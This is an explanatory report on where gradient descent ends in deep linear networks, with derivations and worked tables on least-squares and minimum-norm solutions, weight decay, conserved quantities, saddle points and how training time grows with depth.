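# Where gradient descent ends in deep linear models: the least-squares solution, the initial values, or zero

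## What is a deep linear model, and what are the possible ends of training?

A deep linear model, or deep linear network, is a neural network without nonlinear functions. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A deep linear model only does the multiplications, so its output for an input x is W_N…W_1x, where the depth N is the number of weight matrices. Training starts from some initial weights and runs gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the error on a set of examples.

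A deep linear model computes only linear maps, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix, and the method for finding the best-fitting linear map is two centuries old. If gradient descent on the factors runs forever, it can end at a best fit, but it can also leave some or all of the weights at their starting values or shrink them to zero. The outcome depends on the starting point, the multiplication of the layers, and weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights.

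### Least squares with a single matrix

Linear regression is the case N = 1. There are m examples, each with an input vector and a target vector. The inputs are the columns of a matrix X, and the targets are the columns of a matrix Y. The goal is to find a matrix W that minimizes the error ½‖WX − Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Any such W is a least-squares solution. The gradient of the error is (WX − Y)Xᵀ, and setting it to zero gives WXXᵀ = YXᵀ.

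If the training inputs span the whole input space, XXᵀ is invertible and exactly one matrix satisfies the condition, W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The inputs can span the space only if there are at least as many examples as input dimensions. Wendin and Altafini (2025) assume that XXᵀ is invertible throughout their survey of the field, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

With fewer examples than input dimensions, there is at least one unseen direction, meaning an input direction orthogonal to every training input. How W maps an unseen direction doesn't affect the error, so there are infinitely many least-squares solutions. They all give the same outputs on the training inputs but can differ on other inputs. For example, if the only training example has input (1, 0) and target 2, a row of weights (w₁, w₂) fits it perfectly whenever w₁ = 2, whatever w₂ is. The solutions (2, 0) and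 (2, −40) both have zero error, but for the new input (0, 1) they predict 0 and −40.

The usual way to break the tie is to take the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, which here is (2, 0). Its general formula uses singular values. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, each by some factor of zero or more, and turns the results into perpendicular output directions. The stretching factors are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The pseudo-inverse X⁺ reverses the stretching wherever the singular value of X is nonzero and returns zero for the other directions. For any data, the minimum-norm solution is YX⁺. When XXᵀ has an inverse, this is the formula above. When the examples are linearly independent and fewer than the input dimensions, it becomes Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon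 in Deep Learning* (2024) gives in transposed form. It is also called the "ridgeless" solution because, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) explains, it is the limit of ridge regression (least squares plus a penalty on squared weights) as the penalty goes to zero.

### The same maps, written as a product

A deep linear model replaces the single matrix W with a product W_N…W_1, called the end-to-end map. The factors can have any sizes that fit together, but the rank of the product cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. As long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the product can represent every linear map. Adding layers then "does not alter expressiveness", as Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) put it in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*. This makes the model useful for isolating the effect of depth, because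 if a deep linear network and a single matrix end up in different places, the cause cannot be a difference in what they can represent.

Two things do change. First, each end-to-end map now corresponds to infinitely many settings of the weights. Replacing W_1 by PW_1 and W_2 by W_2P⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the product W_2W_1 unchanged. Wendin and Altafini use this to show that every best setting of the weights belongs to a continuous family that extends to infinity, so none is isolated.

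Second, the loss stops being convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and any point where the gradient of a convex function is zero is a global minimum. Squared error is convex in W but not in the factors, and *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short proof. With two or more layers, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. If the loss were convex, the zero map would therefore be a best fit, and for almost any data it isn't.

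### The loss and the equation for one layer

The loss used from here on is

L = ½‖W_N…W_1X − Y‖² + (λ/2)(‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_N‖²).

The second term is weight decay, with strength λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 switches it off.

The scaling of the loss differs between papers, which matters when λ is positive. Many papers average the error over the m examples instead of summing it, giving a loss of (1/2m)‖W_N…W_1X − Y‖² + (λ′/2)Σ‖W_i‖². Multiplying this by m gives the loss above, with λ = mλ′, and the weights then follow the same path m times faster. Some authors also count layers of neurons, including the input and output, while this report counts matrices. A network with one hidden layer has three layers in their count and N = 2 here.

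Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move along a smooth curve in time t, and a differential equation describes their motion. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, state the gradient for each layer without weight decay. With the decay term added, and with W for the end-to-end map, layer i obeys

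dW_i/dt = −(W_N…W_{i+1})ᵀ (WX − Y)Xᵀ (W_{i−1}…W_1)ᵀ − λW_i.

An empty product, such as the one to the right of the error when i = 1, counts as the identity matrix.

The middle factor, (WX − Y)Xᵀ, is the error gradient from ordinary regression, and it is the same for every layer. It is zero exactly when W is a least-squares solution.

The matrices multiplying the error gradient on either side come from the other layers and together form the depth coupling. Even a large error moves layer i slowly if the other layers are small, and doesn't move it at all if the coupling is zero. With N = 1, both matrices are the identity, so the coupling can never vanish, and the equation has an exact solution. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this effect the dynamical feedback principle in *Position* and illustrate it with scalar weights. If one weight w has to reach a target s on inputs of unit variance,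 then dw/dt = −(w − s), and its speed depends only on the remaining distance. If a product ab has to reach s, then da/dt = −b(ab − s) and db/dt = −a(ab − s), so each weight's speed also depends on the size of the other weight. For s = 2, a single weight starting at zero has an initial speed of 2. If a and b both start at 0.01, each has an initial speed of about 0.02, and if both start at exactly zero, they never move.

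The last term, −λW_i, pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. It doesn't involve the coupling, so it acts even on layers that the data cannot change. An integrating factor, which *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) uses for a related nonlinear network, splits the solution W_i(t) into e^(−λt)W_i(0) and a contribution accumulated from the data. The direct effect of the initial weights therefore decays exponentially whenever λ > 0. They can still have an indirect effect, because they influence the data's contribution.

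### Where training can stop

Gradient flow can converge only to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a minimum if no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss. It is a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In the example with ab and target 2, without decay, the point a = b = 0 is a saddle because the loss falls along a = b and rises along a = −b.

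Bah and colleagues proved that without decay, the weights converge to a single critical point if the training inputs span the input space. This needed proof because the weights could in principle drift forever along one of those unbounded families. They showed that the weights stay bounded, and a bounded gradient flow on a loss of this kind must converge. With λ > 0, boundedness follows directly because the loss never increases and includes the penalty.

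The limit of the end-to-end map does not determine the limit of the weights. In a two-layer model, the map W_2 W_1 is zero whenever W_2 = 0, however large W_1 is. If the layers are scalars a and b with ab = 2, the weights could be (1, 2) or (100, 0.02). Which pair training reaches depends on the initial weights, because gradient flow without weight decay conserves a difference between neighbouring layers, here a² − b². So "training ends at zero" and "training keeps the initial values" are ambiguous unless we say whether we mean the weights or their product.

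Training can end in three ways. In the first, the end-to-end map reaches a least-squares solution, and if there are many, we also need to know which one. In the second, some or all of the weights stay at their starting values. This can happen without decay, either because the coupling is zero or because the weights act on an unseen direction. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the unseen-direction case for ordinary regression, where gradient descent doesn't change the component of the starting weights that is not "seen" by the data. In the third, the decay term dominates and the weights shrink to zero.

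One network can combine these outcomes. Suppose we fit the earlier example, with input (1, 0) and target 2, using two layers, W_1 = (a, c) and W_2 = b. The end-to-end map is (ab, bc). The weight c acts only on the unseen direction, so dc/dt = −λc. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and da/dt = a(2 − λ − a²), which determines where they end.

| Start (a, c, b) | λ | Final weights (a, c, b) | Final end-to-end map |
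|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | (1.41, 0.5, 1.41) | (2, 0.71) |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (1.22, 0, 1.22) | (1.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the network fits the example exactly but does not reach the minimum-norm solution (2, 0). Its response to the unseen direction rises from 0.5 to 0.71 because b grows, even though c does not change. In the second row, the network starts at a saddle point and stays there, so its error does not change. In the third row, weight decay removes the unseen component but also lowers the fitted value from 2 to 1.5.

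With a fixed λ > 0, training can come close to a nonzero least-squares solution but never stop at one. The error gradient is zero at a least-squares solution, so the layer equation reduces to dW_i/dt = −λW_i, and the weights stay constant only if they are all zero.

### Implicit bias

When many solutions fit the data equally well, the data-fitting loss cannot explain why training ends at one rather than another. The preference must come from the training procedure, including its starting point, and is called implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the ideal result as finding a function R of the solution such that gradient flow ends at the zero-error solution with the smallest R. For regression with a single matrix, R is the distance from the starting point. Weight decay, by contrast, is an explicit preference because it is added to the loss.

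Where training ends also matters for practical networks, which often have far more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the examples and predict badly on new data, yet training tends to find ones that predict well, even with no explicit penalty. Vardi reports that for nonlinear networks trained on squared error, researchers do not understand even extremely simple cases.

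For deep linear models, we can derive where training ends. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare these models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to learn what to look for in messier systems. They note that deep linear models share several behaviors with real networks, including long plateaus near saddles, sudden drops in the loss, and a strong dependence of the final solution on the initial weights. An early success was *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which predicted that, with suitably aligned starting weights, a very deep linear network needs only a finite amount more training time than a shallow one. Experiments on images of handwritten digits tested this prediction in networks with up to 99 weight matrices.

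Formulas for the whole training path usually require special conditions, such as uncorrelated inputs of equal variance or layers whose singular directions are aligned at the start. Finding only the endpoint often requires weaker conditions. For example, the convergence theorem of Bah and colleagues holds for any initial weights, but it doesn't determine which critical point the weights reach.

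## Where does training end with a single layer?

With a single weight matrix, the depth coupling is the identity and the layer equation reduces to

dW/dt = YXᵀ − W(XXᵀ + λI).

The right-hand side is linear in W, so we can solve this equation exactly. The solution gives the value W converges to and how fast each part of W gets there.

### One equation per direction

The matrix XXᵀ is the covariance of the inputs, apart from centering and a factor of m. Because it is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_1, v_2, …, which it only scales: XXᵀv_j = s_jv_j. The eigenvalue s_j is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along v_j, so it is zero when v_j is an unseen direction and positive otherwise.

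Let w_j = Wv_j, the model's output for the input v_j. If we know every w_j, we know W. Multiplying the flow equation by v_j gives

dw_j/dt = c_j − (s_j + λ)w_j, with c_j = YXᵀv_j.

The vector c_j measures how the targets vary with the inputs along v_j, and we can call it the signal in that direction. No other direction appears in the equation, so each w_j evolves on its own. If s_j + λ is positive, the solution is

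w_j(t) = w_j* + e^(−(s_j+λ)t)(w_j(0) − w_j*), with w_j* = c_j/(s_j + λ).

The output moves from its initial value to w_j*, and the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate s_j + λ. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) gives the same solution in matrix form for λ = 0. It averages the loss over the examples, which only changes the time scale.

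### Without weight decay

When λ = 0, the weights along a seen direction converge to c_j/s_j. This is the least-squares value because it satisfies WXXᵀ = YXᵀ, and the weights converge to it even if no linear map fits all the examples exactly. Their distance from this value shrinks as e^(−s_jt), so the weights converge faster along directions in which the inputs vary more. With s_j = 0.01, shrinking the distance by a given factor takes a hundred times as long as with s_j = 1.

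In an unseen direction, s_j is zero. The signal is zero too, because Xᵀv_j = 0. The equation becomes dw_j/dt = 0, and the output keeps its initial value forever. Combining the two cases gives

W(∞) = YX⁺ + W(0)(I − XX⁺).

The first term is the minimum-norm solution. In the second, the matrix I − XX⁺ keeps only the part of an input that is orthogonal to every training input.

The earlier example has a single input (1, 0) with target 2. If the weights start at (0, 3), the first weight follows 2(1 − e^(−t)) and the second doesn't move, so training ends at (2, 3). For the new input (0, 1), the trained model predicts 3, which is just the initial value of the second weight.

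The least-squares solution closest to the starting point (0, 3) is (2, 3). In general, training ends at the least-squares solution closest to where it started. Training changes W only in seen directions, and least-squares solutions differ from one another only in unseen directions, which are perpendicular to the seen ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, any other solution is therefore farther from the start than the limit is. If the start is zero, the closest solution is the one with the smallest norm. Zhao (2026) proves this minimum-norm result with the same argument in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

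A theorem in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) extends this result beyond squared error to other measures of the distance between outputs and targets, for models that are linear in their weights and have more weights than examples. The choice of measure affects how much each example changes the weights, but it cannot make them move in an unseen direction.

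Step sizes affect where training ends if they differ between weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states the closest-solution result for a distance weighted by the inverse of a matrix S. If S contains a separate step size for each weight, changing a weight with a larger step size adds less distance than changing one with a smaller step size by the same amount. Suppose the only example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and training starts at zero. With equal step sizes, training ends at (1, 1), the minimum-norm solution. If the first weight's step size is three times the second's, it ends at (1.5, 0.5).

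Training can end at any least-squares solution, depending on the initial values. If the initial values are already a least-squares solution, the gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. The minimum-norm solution may not predict best on new data, so *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) proposes using the training data to help choose the initial values.

### With weight decay

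If λ is positive, then s_j + λ is positive in every direction, and no direction keeps its initial value. Training from any start ends at

W(∞) = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

which is the ridge-regression solution. In a seen direction, it equals the least-squares value multiplied by s_j/(s_j + λ). In an unseen direction, it is zero.

The initial value w_j(0) contributes e^(−(s_j+λ)t)w_j(0) to the output at time t. Without weight decay it would contribute e^(−s_jt)w_j(0), so weight decay multiplies the contribution by e^(−λt). This factor is the same in every direction, and in unseen directions, where s_j = 0, it is the only thing that removes the initial value.

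In the example with λ = 0.1, the first weight ends at 2/1.1 = 1.818 and the second at 0. A larger λ brings the first weight closer to zero, to 0.5 for λ = 3 and about 0.002 for λ = 1,000, but no finite λ makes it exactly zero. The same is true of every seen direction with a nonzero signal, because s_j/(s_j + λ) is always positive. With the same training example, λ = 3 was enough to take all the weights of the two-layer model in the previous section to zero.

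Because of the factor s_j/(s_j + λ), weight decay shrinks the solution most in directions with small s_j. When λ = 0.1, a direction with s_j = 10 keeps 99% of its least-squares value, and one with s_j = 0.01 keeps only 9%. Stopping early without weight decay has a similar effect, because the weights grow slowly in directions with small s_j. From a zero start, gradient flow reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−s_jt) of the least-squares value by time t. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared this with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. When s_j = λ, for instance, the flow has reached 63% of the least-squares value and ridge regression gives 50%. They proved that the flow's expected squared error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at this λ.

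Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, showed that early stopping does not fully replace weight decay. They assume that the targets contain noise and that the true weights are random, with no preferred direction. Apart from trivial cases, gradient descent without decay then predicts worse than ridge regression with the best λ, no matter when it stops. With that λ in the loss, the prediction error falls at every step towards the ridge value, so training to the end is best. In the scaling used here, the best λ is the number of input dimensions times the noise variance, divided by the expected sum of the squared true weights.

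### Why a tiny penalty is not the same as none

Training with a very small λ generally doesn't end near where training with λ = 0 ends. It ends near the minimum-norm solution, because the ridge solution approaches that solution as λ goes to zero. The table shows how the weights in the example, which start at (0, 3), change during training for three values of λ.

| Time t | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
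|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.264, 3) | (1.213, 2.715) | (1.264, 2.997) |
| 10 | (2.000, 3) | (1.818, 1.104) | (1.998, 2.970) |
| 100 | (2.000, 3) | (1.818, 0.000) | (1.998, 2.715) |
| 10,000 | (2.000, 3) | (1.818, 0.000) | (1.998, 0.000) |
| Limit | (2, 3) | (1.818, 0) | (1.998, 0) |

For any positive λ, the weights approach (2/(1 + λ), 0) as t goes to infinity. If λ then goes to zero, this limit becomes (2, 0). Setting λ = 0 first and then letting t go to infinity gives (2, 3). The results differ because the second weight, 3e^(−λt), depends on the product λt. If λ goes to zero while t grows so that λt stays equal to 1, the weights approach (2, 1.104), and fixing λt at other values can give any second weight between 0 and 3. The order of the limits doesn't matter if the initial weights have no unseen component, as when they are all zero.

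A run with weak decay therefore has two stages. By t = 10, the run with λ = 0.001 has almost finished fitting the data, and its weights are close to those of the run without decay. The influence of the initial value 3 then takes thousands more time units to fade, and the training error hardly changes during that time.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, use these two stages to explain grokking, in which a model starts to predict well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. They studied linear regression with more weights than examples and large random initial weights. The seen part of the weights converges quickly, but the unseen part shrinks slowly, because each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The model predicts poorly on new inputs until the unseen part fades. They proved that the delay grows without limit as λ goes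 to zero, and in their experiments the time for the test error to fall below 0.01 grew in proportion to 1/λ. With their default setting of 100 examples, 1,000 weights and ηλ = 0.0001, the unseen part takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

Weight decay removes the effect of the initial weights in the unseen directions, but it sends the model's output there to zero whatever the true value is. If the correct answer for the input (0, 1) were 3, a model that happened to start with that answer would end up predicting 0. Xu and colleagues prove that the final predictions are good only under further conditions, including enough examples relative to the size of the true weights.

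### A penalty towards the initial weights

The penalty can also pull towards the starting point instead of zero. The loss then contains (λ/2)‖W − W(0)‖² in place of (λ/2)‖W‖², and the end value in direction j is

w_j(∞) = (c_j + λw_j(0))/(s_j + λ).

In a seen direction, this is a weighted average of the least-squares value and the initial value, with weights s_j and λ. In an unseen direction, it is the initial value. The example with λ = 0.1 now ends at (1.818, 3). As λ goes to zero, the end point approaches (2, 3), where training without a penalty ends, so the order of the limits no longer matters. If this penalty is very strong, the whole matrix stays near its initial value, whereas ordinary weight decay would bring it near zero.

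Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, use this penalty for very wide nonlinear networks. Each weight in these networks moves so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes in the weights. The one-layer solution then applies, with the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights replacing the inputs. They prove that the network stays nearly linear in the weights when the loss includes the penalty, which earlier work had assumed, and that the approximation error shrinks as the width grows.

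With the penalty, the trained network's predictions approach the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The process's average prediction before any data is the initial network's output, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets. Since a random starting prediction is rarely useful, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also shift the network's outputs so that the user can choose it. On the Kin8nm regression dataset, the penalty and a shift to a starting prediction of zero gave a typical test error of 0.099, against 0.788 for a wide network without the penalty. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

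### Gradient descent with finite steps

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η reaches the same limits as gradient flow if the steps are small enough. Each step multiplies the gap between w_j and its end value by 1 − η(s_j + λ). The gap vanishes if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, s_max, sets the strictest limit, so the condition is

0 < η < 2/(s_max + λ).

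Stark and Steinberger prove convergence under this condition for ordinary weight decay, whether or not λ is zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues obtain the same bound for a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values. When λ = 0, the factor in unseen directions is 1, so the weights keep their initial values in those directions, as they do under gradient flow. For a loss averaged over m examples, the largest allowed step is m times larger.

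Gidel and colleagues derived their step-by-step formula for step sizes below 1/s_max, which is half the limit for convergence when λ = 0. Below 1/s_max, each weight approaches its final value from one side. Above it, the factor is negative in at least one direction, and the output in that direction overshoots on every step. In the example with λ = 0.1, a step size of 1.5 multiplies the gap between the first weight and its final value, 1.818, by −0.65 at each step, so the weight alternates above and below 1.818 as it converges. A step size of 2 multiplies the gap by −1.2, and the weight diverges.

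Larger steps can only partly make up for weak decay. Stark and Steinberger calculate the fixed step size that gives the fastest convergence from a general start. If there are unseen directions, this step size is 2/(s_max + 2λ), and each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking gap by s_max/(s_max + 2λ). With s_max = 1 and λ = 0.001, each step removes only about 0.2% of what remains of the initial values in the unseen directions.

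## What changes when layers are multiplied together?

Without weight decay (λ = 0), as throughout this section, a single-layer model reaches a least-squares solution from every start, but a product of layers does not always do so. The simplest model that shows the difference has one number per layer, w_1, …, w_N, and one training example with input 1 and target s. Its end-to-end map is the product p = w_1w_2…w_N, and its loss is ½(p − s)². There is no unseen direction, so p = s is the only least-squares solution.

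The layer equation becomes

dw_i/dt = k_i(s − p), where k_i is the product of all the weights except w_i.

The number k_i is the depth coupling of layer i. If the squared inputs of several examples add up to v, the weights follow the same path v times as fast, and s is now the best-fitting slope. We can take s to be positive because reversing the signs of the target and one weight together gives an equivalent problem.

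By the product rule, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = (k_1² + … + k_N²)(s − p).

The sum in brackets is never negative, so p can only move towards s and never passes it. With two or more layers, p can fail to reach s only if the sum starts at zero or shrinks to zero.

### What training conserves

Since w_ik_i = p, multiplying the equation for w_i by w_i gives

w_i dw_i/dt = p(s − p).

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so the squares of all the weights rise or fall by the same amount, and each difference w_i² − w_j² keeps its initial value. Suppose s = 1 and two weights start at 3 and 1. Their squares, 9 and 1, both fall by 0.877 during training, and the weights end at 2.850 and 0.351, whose product is 1. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* derives the same conservation law from a symmetry of the loss, which does not change when one weight is multiplied by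 a factor and another is divided by it.

In a chain of N weights, N − 1 independent differences between squared weights stay fixed during training, so the weights can only move along a curve set by their initial values. The fixed differences also limit which weights can change sign, because only a weight with the smallest absolute value can reach zero. For example, if w_2² exceeds w_1² by 0.5 at the start, it always will, so w_2² can never fall below 0.5 and w_2 can never reach zero.

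For matrices, the conserved quantity for each pair of adjacent layers is the matrix

W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, give a short derivation showing that W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} and W_iW_iᵀ change at the same rate. Multiplying the gradient for W_{i+1} by W_{i+1}ᵀ on the left gives the same matrix as multiplying the gradient for W_i by W_iᵀ on the right. Adding this matrix to its transpose gives both rates of change, up to a common sign. The derivation doesn't use the squared-error formula, and Ji and Telgarsky apply it to classification losses.

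Adding up the diagonal entries gives a simpler conserved quantity, the sum of squared weights in one layer minus the sum in the next. Weights that start balanced, with all these conserved matrices equal to zero, stay balanced. The matrix laws constrain training less than the scalar laws do. In an example that Wendin and Altafini simulate, a network with five weight matrices has 198 weights and 84 conserved quantities, so the initial weights confine training to a surface of many dimensions rather than a curve.

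### Which starts reach the target

Suppose first that p starts with the right sign, so p(0) > 0. If p(0) is below s, the squares of all the weights grow. The couplings grow with them, so the error shrinks at least exponentially. If p(0) is above s, the weights shrink, but p never falls below s, so no weight can reach zero. Either way, training ends at p = s.

If exactly one weight is zero, then p = 0, but that weight has a nonzero coupling. It immediately starts to move in the direction that makes p positive, and training reaches s. Ji and Telgarsky suggest starting deep networks in a similar way, with a first layer of zeros and a nonzero product of the remaining layers.

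If two or more weights are zero, every coupling contains at least one of them, so every weight keeps its initial value, including the nonzero ones. Wendin and Altafini show that a chain's only critical points are these and the points with p = s.

In the remaining cases, the product starts with the wrong sign, p(0) < 0. Then p(s − p) is negative, so the squares of all the weights fall by the same amount, and the weight smallest in magnitude reaches zero first. If no other weight has the same magnitude, the others are still nonzero at that point. Its coupling is therefore nonzero, so the weight crosses zero. This makes the product positive, and it then converges to s.

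If two or more weights tie for the smallest absolute value, they approach zero together. Each tied weight's coupling contains another tied weight, so the couplings shrink to zero with the weights, and no weight crosses zero. Training ends with the tied weights at zero and p = 0. Any larger weight w_j stops at a nonzero value whose square is w_j(0)² minus the square of a tied weight's initial value.

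All the failures occur when p(0) is negative or zero and at least two weights tie for the smallest absolute value. The table gives examples for s = 1.

| Initial weights | p(0) | Final weights | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | (2.850, 0.351) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1.272, 0.786) | 1 |
| (1, −0.9) | −0.9 | (1.049, 0.954) | 1 |
| (1, −1.1) | −1.1 | (−0.949, −1.054) | 1 |
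| (1, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −1, 2) | −2 | (0, 0, 1.732) | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |

So weights can shrink to zero without weight decay. The start (1, −1) is the simplest case. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) gives a mirror image, with target −1 and two equal positive weights, and notes that gradient descent with small steps also converges to (0, 0). Equal weights get equal updates and stay equal, so their product can never be negative.

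A tie needs two absolute values to be exactly equal. Starting weights with a tie form a set of measure zero, so a random draw from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian has probability zero of producing one. A deliberate choice of starting weights can easily produce a tie, however. Orthogonal initialization, a popular method for deep networks, starts each layer at a random orthogonal matrix, and the only orthogonal 1 × 1 matrices are 1 and −1. Shamir points out that a chain that starts this way can fail to converge. All its weights tie, so it fails whenever the product has the wrong sign, which happens for half of all combinations of signs.

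### How two layers get across zero

With N = 2, we can draw the whole picture in a plane. The conserved difference c = w_1² − w_2² makes each path a piece of a hyperbola. The sum of the squared couplings is w_1² + w_2², which equals √(c² + 4p²), so the equation for p needs nothing from the start except c:

dp/dt = √(c² + 4p²)(s − p).

When the product p reaches zero from below, its speed is |c|s, so any imbalance c between the layers, however small, is enough for it to pass through zero. If c = 0, the speed is 2|p|(s − p), which vanishes at p = 0, so a negative product approaches zero without reaching it.

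The sum of the weights determines which side they end up on. Adding the two layer equations gives

d(w_1 + w_2)/dt = (s − p)(w_1 + w_2),

so w_1 + w_2 never changes sign. If it is positive at the start, both weights end positive, and if it is negative, both end negative. The line w_1 = −w_2 separates these two basins of attraction. Starts on the line stay on it. Those with p(0) < 0 slide into the saddle at the origin, and the origin itself is the only other point on the line. The starts (1, −0.9) and (1, −1.1) lie on opposite sides. They end at weights of opposite sign that compute the same map.

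Wendin and Altafini also give the end point. Solving w_1w_2 = s together with w_1² − w_2² = c yields

w_1² = ½(c + √(c² + 4s²)), w_2² = ½(−c + √(c² + 4s²)).

The path has an explicit formula as well. If the two weights start equal and nonzero, then dp/dt = 2p(s − p), and

p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p(0) − 1)e^(−2st)).

For unequal weights, let q = (w_1 + w_2)² and r = √(c² + 4s²). The differential equation for q is quadratic in q, and we can integrate it. The ratio (q − 2s − r)/(q − 2s + r) equals its initial value times e^(−rt), and p = (q − c²/q)/4 whenever q is not zero. *Exact solutions* uses hyperbolic functions for the unequal case instead. Near the end, the error shrinks at the rate r, which is at least 2s, so imbalance speeds up the final convergence.

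The formula for unequal weights also shows how long training takes when its path passes near the saddle. Let s = 1 and start at (1, −1 + ε) for a small positive ε. The product reaches half its target after about 0.35 + ln(1/ε) time units, which is 7.3 units for ε = 0.001 and 14.2 for ε = 0.000001. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds only 2.3 units, so with two layers even passing very close to the saddle delays training only slightly.

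### Waiting times from a small start

Small positive weights satisfy the condition for reaching s, but they also make the couplings small. If all N weights are equal and positive, each is p^(1/N), and each coupling is p^(1−1/N). There are N squared couplings in the sum, so

dp/dt = N p^(2−2/N)(s − p).

*Exact solutions* derives this equation. For N = 1 it is dp/dt = s − p. For N ≥ 2 the factor multiplying (s − p) is close to zero when p is, and it grows as p grows. Nam and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer property. With two layers, p follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for a long time before rising quickly, whereas with a single layer it starts moving toward s immediately.

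Integrating the equation gives the length of the wait. For two layers, the time to reach s/2 is about ln(s/p(0))/(2s). For N ≥ 3 and a small p(0), it is about

1 / ((N − 2) s p(0)^(1−2/N)).

With s = 1 and p(0) = 10⁻⁶, the waits are about 7, 100 and 500 time units for two, three and four layers. The jump from 7 to 100 comes from the shape of the loss near the origin. When all the weights equal w, the loss there is close to ½s² − sw^N. For N = 2 this is a downward-curving parabola, and the weights move away from the origin exponentially fast, so shrinking p(0) by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the wait. For N ≥ 3 all the second derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin, so the surface there is much flatter, and shrinking p(0) by a given factor multiplies the wait.

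For two layers, the wait still grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. Gidel and colleagues start both weights at e^(−δ) and measure time in units of δ. As δ grows, the curve for the product p approaches a step that stays at zero until the rescaled time 1/s and then jumps to s.

During a long wait, there is little sign that training will succeed. In the run with four layers, s = 1 and p(0) = 10⁻⁶, the product is still only 0.000025 at t = 400 and 0.0025 at t = 490, but it reaches 0.99 by t = 501. For most of the run, the loss is almost exactly that of a chain with two weights at zero, which will never move.

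The effect of depth on the wait depends on whether we fix the initial product or the initial size of each weight. The table gives the time for equal weights to reach p = ½ in each case, in that order, when s = 1.

| Number of layers N | Wait if p(0) = 10⁻⁶ | Wait if every weight starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 99 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 500 | 50 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
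| 10 | 7,900 | 12.5 million |
| 100 | 7,700 | about 10⁹⁶ |

In the middle column, the wait grows at first, peaks at around 25 layers and then slowly falls. A hundred equal weights with a product of 10⁻⁶ are each about 0.87, which is not small. *Exact solutions* found that, in this setting, great depth adds only a finite delay. The paper also accounts for the smaller steps that deeper chains need, with step size proportional to 1/N when N is large. The number of extra steps then levels off as depth grows, at a value proportional to s/p(0). This value can still be very large if p(0) is tiny, and the result requires p(0) to stay the same as layers are added. In the right-hand column, p(0) is 10^(−N), and the wait grows exponentially with depth.

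For a given product, a chain learns most slowly when its weights are equal, because equal weights minimize the sum of squared couplings, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Two weights that start at 0.001 take 6.9 time units to reach p = ½. Starting them at 1 and 0.000001 gives the same product but takes only 0.6 time units, about as long as with one layer, because the large weight gives the small one a coupling near 1 from the beginning.

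### Exponential training times in deep chains

Shamir proved that for two standard kinds of starting weights, the number of gradient descent steps grows exponentially with the depth of the chain.

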